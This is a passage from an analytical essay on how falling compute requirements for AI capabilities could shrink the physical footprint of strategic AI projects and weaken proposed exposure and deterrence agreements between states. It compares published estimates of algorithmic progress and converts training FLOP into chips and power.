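# Algorithmic efficiency and the physical footprint of strategic AI compute

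## Why does the size of an AI project matter to agreements that keep it exposed?

Algorithmic efficiency describes how much computation a method needs to produce an AI model of a given ability. Researchers improve it from year to year with better model designs, training procedures and data, so an ability that once took a warehouse full of processors later takes a fraction of them. This matters mostly for cost, but it also matters for security between states, because the computation behind an advanced model runs at sites with chips, power lines and cooling equipment that a rival can see and could attack. Several proposals for stability between states competing in AI depend on those sites staying large enough to find.

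A developer uses computation, or "compute", at two stages. In training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, over a vast body of data until the model performs well. In inference, the trained model runs to answer questions or carry out tasks. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the training of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs. A few GPUs are enough to run the trained model, though a state that wanted thousands of copies working on weapons research would need many more GPUs. Strategic compute is therefore the compute a state would need to both train and run a model that decisively shifts the balance between rivals.

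A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that went into the final version of the model, the measure used by the research organisation Epoch AI in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. These totals are so large that analysts write them in powers of ten, where 1e26 means a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 1e26 FLOP.

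Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure mixed collections of them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, drawing over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Algorithmic progress is the factor by which better methods and data reduce the training compute needed for a fixed capability each year. If the factor is three, a developer next year can match this year's model with a third of the FLOP. The published estimates that Barnett collects range from 3 to 60 a year.

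### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang start from the prospect of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled it alone might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undo its rivals' nuclear deterrent. Those rivals could not rely on assurances of peaceful intent, so they would have strong reason to disable the project before it finished. A state that expected this would hesitate to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

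They describe the sabotage as a ladder. It begins with espionage, through which a state learns what it could attack. Next comes covert interference, such as insiders tampering with training data or weights. Above that are open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or the power plant that feeds it, then missile strikes on the buildings, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Spelling out the rungs in advance is meant to let a rival read a low one as a warning.

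MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM works by pre-emption, and they compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. No state has to absorb an attack and retaliate, and the likelihood of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace the saboteur. However, rivals must be able to find the target and damage it in time.

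Nuclear deterrence is most stable when each side has some weapons that the other cannot find, such as missiles on submerged submarines, because those guarantee retaliation. Under MAIM, by contrast, a project that nobody can find makes deterrence fail, because its owner has nothing to fear and its rivals, if they suspect that it exists, have reason to act early and on poor information.

Rivals also need enough time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. David Abecassis, a critic, objected that this could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years by most projections. Neither side can point to a case, but the disagreement matters less if rivals can watch the site being built, because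 a large site takes far longer than weeks to build.

Another objection is that the threat of sabotage might not deter a state at all. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND argued that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined racer would have to divert a lot of money and time from research to protecting itself, and that the effort would reveal to everyone what it was doing. This is a fair answer for a project that fills several enormous buildings, but a weaker one for a small project, because protecting it is less expensive and less likely to be noticed.

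### What an exposure agreement would ask of states

Under an exposure agreement, which has so far only been proposed, rivals would leave their main AI sites visible and vulnerable instead of hiding, hardening or dispersing them. States would give up protections that most military planners would recommend.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other's missiles. They suggest similar formal understandings about AI, under which neither side would fortify its datacentres against attack. They would also have states build the sites far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians. They foresee measures to verify where chips are, as well as inspections, possibly using AI intermediaries that could check a site without revealing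 its secrets.

The treaty mainly restricted launchers and large radars, which stood in the open where satellites could count them, so neither government had to take the other's word. Governments could verify an agreement on AI sites the same way only as long as the sites were similarly large.

All this remains a proposal. When Hendrycks and Khoja defended it in September 2025, they were still recommending steps to governments. They allowed for a minimal version without a treaty, in which states only spy, signal and threaten. Stronger versions include verification. In both, a state that begins to harden its sites sends its rivals a signal, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", which could cover many responses.

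Related proposals rely more on counting and inspection than on the threat of attack. Barnett analyses a regime in which states ban training runs above a set number of FLOP and gather all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored datacentres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would track chips from the factory onward rather than rely on a search for secret datacentres, partly because they expect covert sites to be hard to detect. The politics of these schemes are quite unlike those of MAIM, but they too depend on dangerous training runs being large. A ban on large runs is of little use once a small run can produce a dangerous system, and accounting for 99% of a country's chips is enough only if the missing 1% could not train anything decisive.

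### Few sites, and large ones

The argument that AI projects are exposed today rests mostly on their size. Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. A determined government could tighten security, and stockpiles would cushion a disruption to the chip supply, but it is harder to do anything about a project's size.

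The largest sites are conspicuous. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing hardware and the Colossus 2 site at about 946 MW. Both exceed the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch's researchers, who don't have the powers of an intelligence service, worked out these figures from satellite images, building permits, company statements and, in some cases, the cooling equipment visible from outside. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

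The sites are also few, and they cluster in a few countries. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In China, Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An exposure agreement between the United States and China would therefore start from very unequal holdings, and the side with the smaller sites would reveal less than the other.

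The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of global AI compute. That was up from about 15% in late 2025, when it tracked only 13 large American sites, so the rise reflects wider tracking as well as new construction. More than half of the world's AI compute was still elsewhere, some of it in smaller facilities. This doesn't weaken an exposure agreement as long as a decisive project needs a giant site. If a mid-sized site were enough, the untracked compute would matter a great deal.

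The guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM relies on outsiders being able to observe compute, chips and datacentres, while progress may come just as well from new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data, which leave no visible physical trace. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took much less money and infrastructure to build than comparable American models, and it surprised senior officials in Washington.

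Observers who judged DeepSeek by its buildings misjudged its models, which supports part of the argument. But DeepSeek matched abilities that American companies had already reached and then published the result, so the example does not show that a developer of its size could take a decisive lead in secret.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, writing that AI-assisted verification could help "in the far future", when development needs less centralisation or fewer computational resources. The commentator objects that the tools do not exist and might still not exist when they become necessary. Both sides agree that the required compute may fall and that a fall would weaken exposure, but they disagree about how soon that might happen. The timing depends on rates of change, and a useful estimate requires converting FLOP into the size of the buildings needed.

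### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

The physical footprint of an amount of compute is the chips, megawatts and sites that it requires. Two short formulas give the first two:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training)

power = chips × watts per chip, with servers and cooling included

Peak speed is the maker's figure for a chip that never has to wait for data from memory or for results from other chips. Real chips wait constantly, and utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that they achieve. Large training runs typically manage 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, its page on how it sizes published models. The same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate total computation from chip time. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP per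 second. Epoch multiplied that time by the peak speed and an assumed 30% utilisation to get 8.1e21 FLOP.

A run of 5e26 FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 145,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 145 MW at 1 kilowatt (kW) each. This assumes that each chip has a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second, which is close to an H100, and runs at 40% utilisation. Each chip then delivers 4e14 useful FLOP per second, or about 3.5e21 FLOP over the 8.64 million seconds of the run.

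The run is realistic. *Power & grid demand*, a third-party site that republishes Epoch's table of models, lists xAI's Grok 4 at about 5e26 FLOP, its largest entry. The run's power draw is also plausible. S&P Global reported in August 2025, from an analysis by the power-industry institute EPRI, that frontier training runs drew about 100 to 150 MW each.

The power estimates all depend on the figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent. An H100 draws 700 watts. Epoch multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server, including its ordinary processors and networking, and by a further 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. That comes to nearly 1.4 kW, so the example run would need about 200 MW on actual H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, which at the site's 946 MW is roughly 0.9 kW each before cooling.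 One kilowatt is therefore about right for a recent cluster and too low for an older one. It will not stay right for long, because chips keep becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a companion page on GPU clusters, assumes that their performance per watt grows 1.26-fold a year, which reduces the megawatts a run needs but not the number of H100-equivalents.

The other inputs can move the answer by as much.

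| Training run | H100-equivalents | Power at 1 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 5e26 FLOP, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 145,000 | 145 MW |
| Same run at 30% utilisation | 193,000 | 193 MW |
| Same run at 50% utilisation | 116,000 | 116 MW |
| Same run over 200 days | 72,000 | 72 MW |
| Same ability with methods three times as efficient, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 48,000 | 48 MW |

Duration stands out because the developer chooses it. Training a given model takes a certain number of FLOP, and chips perform them at a limited rate, so the number of chips needed depends on how long the training runs. A developer willing to wait can use fewer chips but will finish later than a rival with more.

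### What a threefold gain does to the footprint

The last row of the table bears on exposure. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a third of the training compute, the run would shrink from 5e26 to about 1.7e26 FLOP. Nothing else in the formulas changes, so the number of chips would also fall to a third, about 48,000, and the power would fall from 145 MW to about 48 MW. The project would then no longer be large enough for Epoch's list of AI sites and would be among the facilities under 100 MW that Epoch calls harder to find.

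A developer could also use the efficiency gain to finish sooner. The original 145,000 chips would then take about 33 days instead of 100. The site would look the same from outside, but rivals would have a third of the time to notice the run, argue about it and escalate step by step.

Outside observers would have trouble telling that any of this had happened. Even the estimates that Epoch labels "confident" can be off by up to a factor of three in either direction, which is as large as the gain in the example. An intelligence service with better sources would estimate chips and power more accurately, but it could not learn from the building how much ability a rival's engineers can now get out of each FLOP.

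The biggest AI projects, however, have been growing. Epoch AI found that the power demand of frontier training runs has risen 2.2-fold a year and expects the largest to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a fixed ability, but developers have so far used all of those savings, and much more compute, to build more capable models. An exposure agreement has to keep the project that could decide the contest exposed. If the ability needed to decide it stays fixed while methods improve, that project gets smaller every year, which makes it cheaper to protect and easier to miss. The project stays as large as ever, and the agreement can keep working, if the needed ability rises fast enough to use up the savings from better methods.

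## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress run from about 1.6× to about 60× a year. Two years after a training run of 5e26 FLOP, reaching the same capability would take about 2e26 FLOP at the lowest rate and about 1.4e23 FLOP, or 3,600 times less than the original run, at the highest. Poor data account for some of this gap, but researchers have also used "algorithmic progress" to refer to different measurements.

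### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Researchers can observe it fairly directly from models' release dates, training compute and measured ability, by looking for later models that performed as well with less compute.

Frontier progress concerns the models that set new records. Their developers usually had better methods and more compute than the previous record holder, so researchers have to work out how much each contributed. They use a statistical model to estimate what a developer in 2020 would have achieved with the compute of 2025, because nobody ran that experiment. They often express the result as effective compute, which is the compute a developer used multiplied by the efficiency gained since some starting date.

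Catch-up progress is likely to be faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and may be able to read how the leader reached it. It may also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which the leader can't do because no stronger model exists yet. Frontier progress could still be faster if extra compute achieved very little there, because better methods would then account for most of each new record.

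### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They studied pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. They measured ability by the model's "loss", which falls as its predictions improve. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the data covered 231 models, and the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

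That range converts to roughly 2–6× a year, the figure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives, citing a 2024 study. This range now looks too narrow. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, Anson Ho kept the central estimate of 3× but gave a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, calculated from updated data. He also described a weakness in one of his own statistical models, the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any one date. The MIT researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could distort the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

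It is also hard to identify the innovations behind the estimated gain. The 2024 estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold over eleven years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed known innovations from small models to measure how much compute each one saved. Even with a generous allowance for innovations they did not test, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. Much of the remainder appears only in larger training runs.

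The 2024 estimate also ends just before late 2024, when developers began putting much more effort into post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and to reason through a problem before it answers. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves this work out.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark, or test of AI ability, can track progress for long. Almost every model does poorly on a new one, but within a year or two the best models answer nearly all of it correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. When the same models have taken two benchmarks, researchers can tell from the scores which is harder, and can then compare models that never took the same test.

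Ho and colleagues gave each model a number for its capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. They then searched for the numbers that best reproduced the real scores under one formula:

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The curve S rises from 0% to 100%, slowly at both ends and steeply in the middle. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 2.65. The calculation uses neither compute nor release dates, so the scale does not assume any rate of algorithmic progress.

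The next step separates compute from methods:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains from more compute when its methods stay the same, and b is the quality of those methods. Compute and methods improved together over the years, so k and b are hard to estimate separately from the whole history. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from model families in which Meta had used a single recipe to train several sizes. They had enough data for the LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168.

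Once k is known, each other model's b can be calculated from its capability and compute. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The result depends heavily on k. If k is small, extra compute achieves little, and more of the improvement must come from better methods. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a rate of 4× a year, using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20×, and the full range across the families is 1–50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Twelve models from one company are limited evidence for a rate meant to apply to the whole field.

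Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, which they call the frontier of algorithmic quality. These models achieved the most for their compute, though some are small and well short of any record. Progress among them was faster, at about 9× a year with a range of 3–40×. This comes closer to catch-up progress, although the estimate excludes models they knew to be distilled. Including those models lowered their estimate for record-setting models only from 6× to 5×.

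Their appendix checks these results in several ways. When they looked for later models that matched an earlier capability with less compute, the yearly reduction ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20×. Estimating k from all models at once, instead of within families, gave 2.7× for record-setting models. This is probably too low, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and the calculation counts some of the benefit of better methods as a benefit of compute. Central estimates from this one dataset still range from 2.7× to 20×, depending on reasonable choices about how to analyse it.

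### An estimate from the length of tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, as timed by skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues relate it to compute as follows, with every growth rate in logarithms:

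growth of time horizon = elasticity × (growth of training compute + algorithmic progress)

The elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. The estimate from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. At that elasticity, effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for better methods.

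The 3.5× figure estimates frontier progress, since METR's trend follows the leading models, and unlike the 2024 figure it includes post-training. Its 95% interval is roughly 2–37×. Its closeness to the older 3× is only limited reassurance, because the estimate depends heavily on the trend's doubling time, which Tadepalli puts at four to seven months. The 3.5× figure holds only for the slower trend. With a doubling time of four months and the other inputs unchanged, the same formula gives about 24× a year, though this isn't a serious estimate because the other inputs have probably changed as well.

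### The dispute over 60× a year

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher set out to measure only catch-up progress, using models from 2023 to 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line to their compute against release date, and its slope gives the yearly reduction in compute at that level.

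Twelve levels had enough models to fit a line, and the results ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. Scher also averaged the slopes, weighting each level by how much he trusted it, and got 57×, which he rounds to 60×. Without the 30,000× result, at 45 points, the same weights give an average of about 25×.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth as much training compute and scored higher. That rate of reduction equals about 40× a year. However, Scher chose the pair partly because both models were near the best efficiency at the time of their release, and one pair cannot establish a trend.

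Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were largely responsible for the result. Both were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so almost any later model would look efficient beside them. He suggested one figure for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but noted that this was a large change from removing so few models.

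Shah also thought that such a wide spread of slopes showed the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the particular number, but maintained that catch-up progress is nearer to 10× or 30× a year than to the 3× he had previously believed. Most of his slopes are well above 3×, which is somewhat persuasive because random error should push some far below 3× as well as far above it.

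The objection to benchmark scores is harder to answer. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Either would make a later, smaller model look more capable than it is. Scher accepted both as important limitations. Shah added that reasoning models use more compute per answer, so a developer can use less compute in training but more in inference. Scher regarded reasoning as ordinary algorithmic progress, comparable to earlier changes in model design. Scher is right about the size of a training run, but a state also has to run the model, so the reduction in training compute overstates the overall reduction.

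Scher and Shah ended up with fairly similar views. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP and scored 65.9 on the index. In his original analysis, Scher forecast that a year later some model would reach 65 points with about 1.9e23 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute. Shah's own forecast was about 3e23 FLOP, a reduction of nearly 13 times, but he thought that changes in benchmark scores would overstate real catch-up progress. Scher's general forecast was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2–200×.

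### Estimates from 2026

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a far larger sample of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of each score came from compute, from methods shared across the field and from methods particular to one developer. Shared methods alone cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first part of the period and the last. The midpoints of those parts are about 20 months apart, which gives a fall of about 3.5× a year.

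Followers can use more than shared methods. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest training run that reached a modest fixed score of 15%, after correcting for guessing. It fell by a factor of 50 among major developers and by nearly 8,000 when small developers were included. Over the two and a half years of data, these reductions come to at least 5× and 36× a year. The same dataset therefore gives figures close to both the low and the high estimates, depending on which developers are included. The 8,000-fold result deserves caution because it rests on an easy target and on the most extreme small models in a large sample.

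Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold between the top models of the first and last periods they studied. Over the same years, developers behind the frontier greatly reduced the compute they needed for a given capability.

The lowest estimates come from much smaller models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (2019) to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Contestants all use the same data and eight H100s, and publish every record. Gundlach found that the FLOP needed had fallen about 30-fold in seven years, or 1.6× a year. A rough allowance for better training data raises the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2× a year.

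The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates a similar rate from the cost of matching GPT-2, which fell by a factor of about 600, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73. The essay's rough breakdown assigns 6× to cheaper hardware, 2.5× to tuning software for the hardware, 5× to better learning algorithms and 8× to better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed, together by a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. The author claims no expertise and offers the split as a plausibility check. Both calculations concern a model that is very weak by current standards, so they provide little evidence about the post-training that makes recent models useful.

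In the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess was that algorithmic progress across all training, including post-training, was around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2–50×. He added that his answer might change from day to day. In October 2026, Tadepalli still found that estimates from different sources differed by a factor of ten.

| Estimate | Measure and period | Yearly reduction | Range | Halving time at the central figure |
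|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Loss in pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× | about 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, record-setting models | 38 benchmarks, mainly from 2023 | 6× | 1–50× | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Same benchmarks | 9× | 3–40× | 3.8 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 2–37× | 6.6 months |
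| Scher for MIRI, median | Catch-up on a ten-benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2–30,000× between levels | 3 months |
| Scher for MIRI, weighted average | Same index | 57× | 2–30,000× between levels | 2.1 months |
| Scher for MIRI, forecast | Judgement on catch-up over the next year | 20× | 2–200× | 2.8 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods | MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | 3.5× | not annualised | 6.7 months |
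| Gundlach, same data | Loss at GPT-2 size, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | not given | 17 months |
| Gundlach, with better data | Same contest, plus GPT-2 replications | 2.2× | not given | 11 months |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | Judgement on all training | 10× | 2–50× | 3.6 months |

The ranges are not directly comparable because some are 80% or 95% statistical intervals, while Scher's first two show only the spread of his slopes.

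### Why the numbers differ

Estimates based on loss are generally lower than estimates based on benchmarks, partly because of better training data. Loss measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. A developer that fills its training data with textbooks and worked solutions may improve a model's exam results much more than its general prediction. Gundlach's comparison holds the data fixed, so it excludes these gains, but they reduce the compute a state needs if it wants a model to do particular work.

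Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress if companies train models to do well on them. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing models' capabilities on benchmarks that AI companies publicise with those on benchmarks that the companies do not. Models scored 0.12 higher on the publicised benchmarks, on a scale where the frontier rises 0.55 a year, and the difference could have been due to chance. This suggests that training for the test does not explain most of the measured progress, although the comparison could not detect a problem that affects all benchmarks equally.

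Post-training widens the gap between older and newer estimates. Ho reports in an essay for Epoch AI that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Such a gain raises any estimate that covers 2024 and 2025, but it happened once and may not recur each year. Companies publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, so even the newer estimates mostly reflect pre-training.

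Another difference is what counts as training compute. Researchers usually count only the final model's own training run, so if a developer distilled that model from a larger one, the larger model's training is left out. DistilBERT, an early example described in the same essay, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Only a developer that already has access to the larger model gets this saving, because anyone else would have to train that model first.

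### The rate for a state that wants to match a known capability

For a state that wants to match a capability a rival already has, the relevant measure is catch-up progress on useful tasks, across all stages of training. Estimates of frontier progress instead measure how much compute and methods each contributed to new records. Loss-based estimates leave out some of the compute savings the state could make.

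The most relevant estimates are the 9× and 10× a year from Ho and colleagues' most efficient models and direct comparisons, and Scher's median of 16×. Allowing for some inflation of benchmark scores, about 10× a year is a reasonable central figure, with 3× as a slow case and 20× as a fast one. The evidence doesn't rule out rates outside this range. If the known model took 5e26 FLOP, matching it two years later would take about 5.6e25 FLOP in the slow case, 5e24 in the central case and 1.3e24 in the fast case, so the slow and fast cases would differ by a factor of more than 40.

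How much compute the follower saves also depends on how efficient the leader was. This is why Shah's objection about Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B matters, even though removing those models barely changed Scher's result. A state chasing a wasteful leader can save a great deal of compute in the first few months by avoiding the waste. If the leader already used the best methods available, the follower has to wait for new methods or learn from the leader's model.

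These catch-up rates are too optimistic for a state trying to build a decisive capability before anyone else, because no earlier model exists for it to copy or distil. The estimates of frontier progress, roughly 3–6× a year, are the better guide to what improved methods can contribute.

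## Do the savings reach a small or isolated project?

Most published rates of algorithmic progress come from developers who enlarged their training runs every year and could read one another's papers. A project could save less than the average rate suggests if it has to stay small or is cut off from the rest of the field.

### Improvements that grow with the run

A scale-dependent improvement is a method whose compute saving grows with the size of the training run. It might halve the compute needed to train a small model but cut it to a hundredth for a very large one. A developer who trains only small models would get little of the benefit.

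Gundlach and colleagues looked for such improvements after their tests on small models left most of the estimated 22,000-fold gain unexplained. In those tests, on a language model with 3.6 million weights, most modern components cut compute by less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings together predicts that a modern model needs 21.7 times less compute than the best design of the early 2010s, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold.

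That older design is the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, can compare all the words in a passage directly, and almost every current language model uses it. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 20 or 30 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the Transformer at a fairly high loss and 29 times as much at a lower loss, so the Transformer's advantage grew as the loss fell. They also compared a modern Transformer with one built from 2017 components, and the modern version's advantage stayed almost constant.

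They identified one other improvement that depends on scale, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 rule favoured larger models, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule corrected it by putting more of the compute into text. The two rules do about equally well up to a certain size, beyond which the newer one saves more and more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3e22 FLOP, roughly what a notable model used in 2023. At that size, all the improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of this gain, and adding the Chinchilla rule brings the share to 88%. They calculate these shares on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. At 1e16 FLOP, the total saving is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of chip progress would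 bring at the historical rate (Moore's law).

Even the larger total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better training data or many small innovations could account for the gap, but so could an error in the very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the total would be 485-fold if the difference in slope between the two designs were 25% smaller, and about 36,000-fold if it were 25% larger. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large it becomes.

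### Progress that disappears when runs stop growing

The fitted curves show how this affects measured progress. Some loss always remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the excess loss, falls as training compute C rises:

excess loss = A × C^(−α)

The constant A differs between designs, as does the slope α, which is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A tenfold larger Transformer run therefore cuts the excess loss by 19%. For the same cut, an LSTM run must grow by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24. Each time the Transformer run grows tenfold, its saving over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold. If we assume, for illustration, that the saving is 10× at 1e16 FLOP, larger runs compare as follows.

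| Transformer run | LSTM run with the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1e16 FLOP | 1e17 FLOP | 10× |
| 1e18 FLOP | 6e19 FLOP | 60× |
| 1e20 FLOP | 3.6e22 FLOP | 360× |
| 1e22 FLOP | 2.1e25 FLOP | 2,100× |

Suppose one developer adopts the Transformer, never improves its methods again and makes its runs four times larger each year. Its saving over the LSTM grows about 1.7-fold a year, which an analyst using the LSTM as the baseline would record as algorithmic progress. If a second developer uses the same methods but keeps its runs at 1e16 FLOP, the analyst would record no progress after the initial switch. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in their projections, where a series of ever larger Transformers of one design appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

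A state that wants to match a known capability has a fixed target, so it stays on one row of the table. Adopting the better method gives it the whole saving for that row at once, but it saves no more until somebody finds another method. Estimates that compare ever larger models can therefore show a continuing fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability when only the size of the runs has grown. Scher's catch-up estimate for MIRI avoids this particular error because it compares models that reached the same score with less compute.

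The experiments were also far smaller than any project that would worry a rival state. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs 1e16 FLOP in 25 seconds. A thousand of them running for 100 days would perform about 3.5e24 FLOP, around 270 times the size of the 2023 run in the extrapolation. Such a project would have nearly all the benefit of the Transformer. It would be at a disadvantage only if the savings from newer improvements keep growing between its size and the leader's. If a future method had the same advantage in slope as the Transformer, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would still gain, but its saving would be about a sixth as large as the leader's, so the leader would pull further ahead.

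### Scale or better data?

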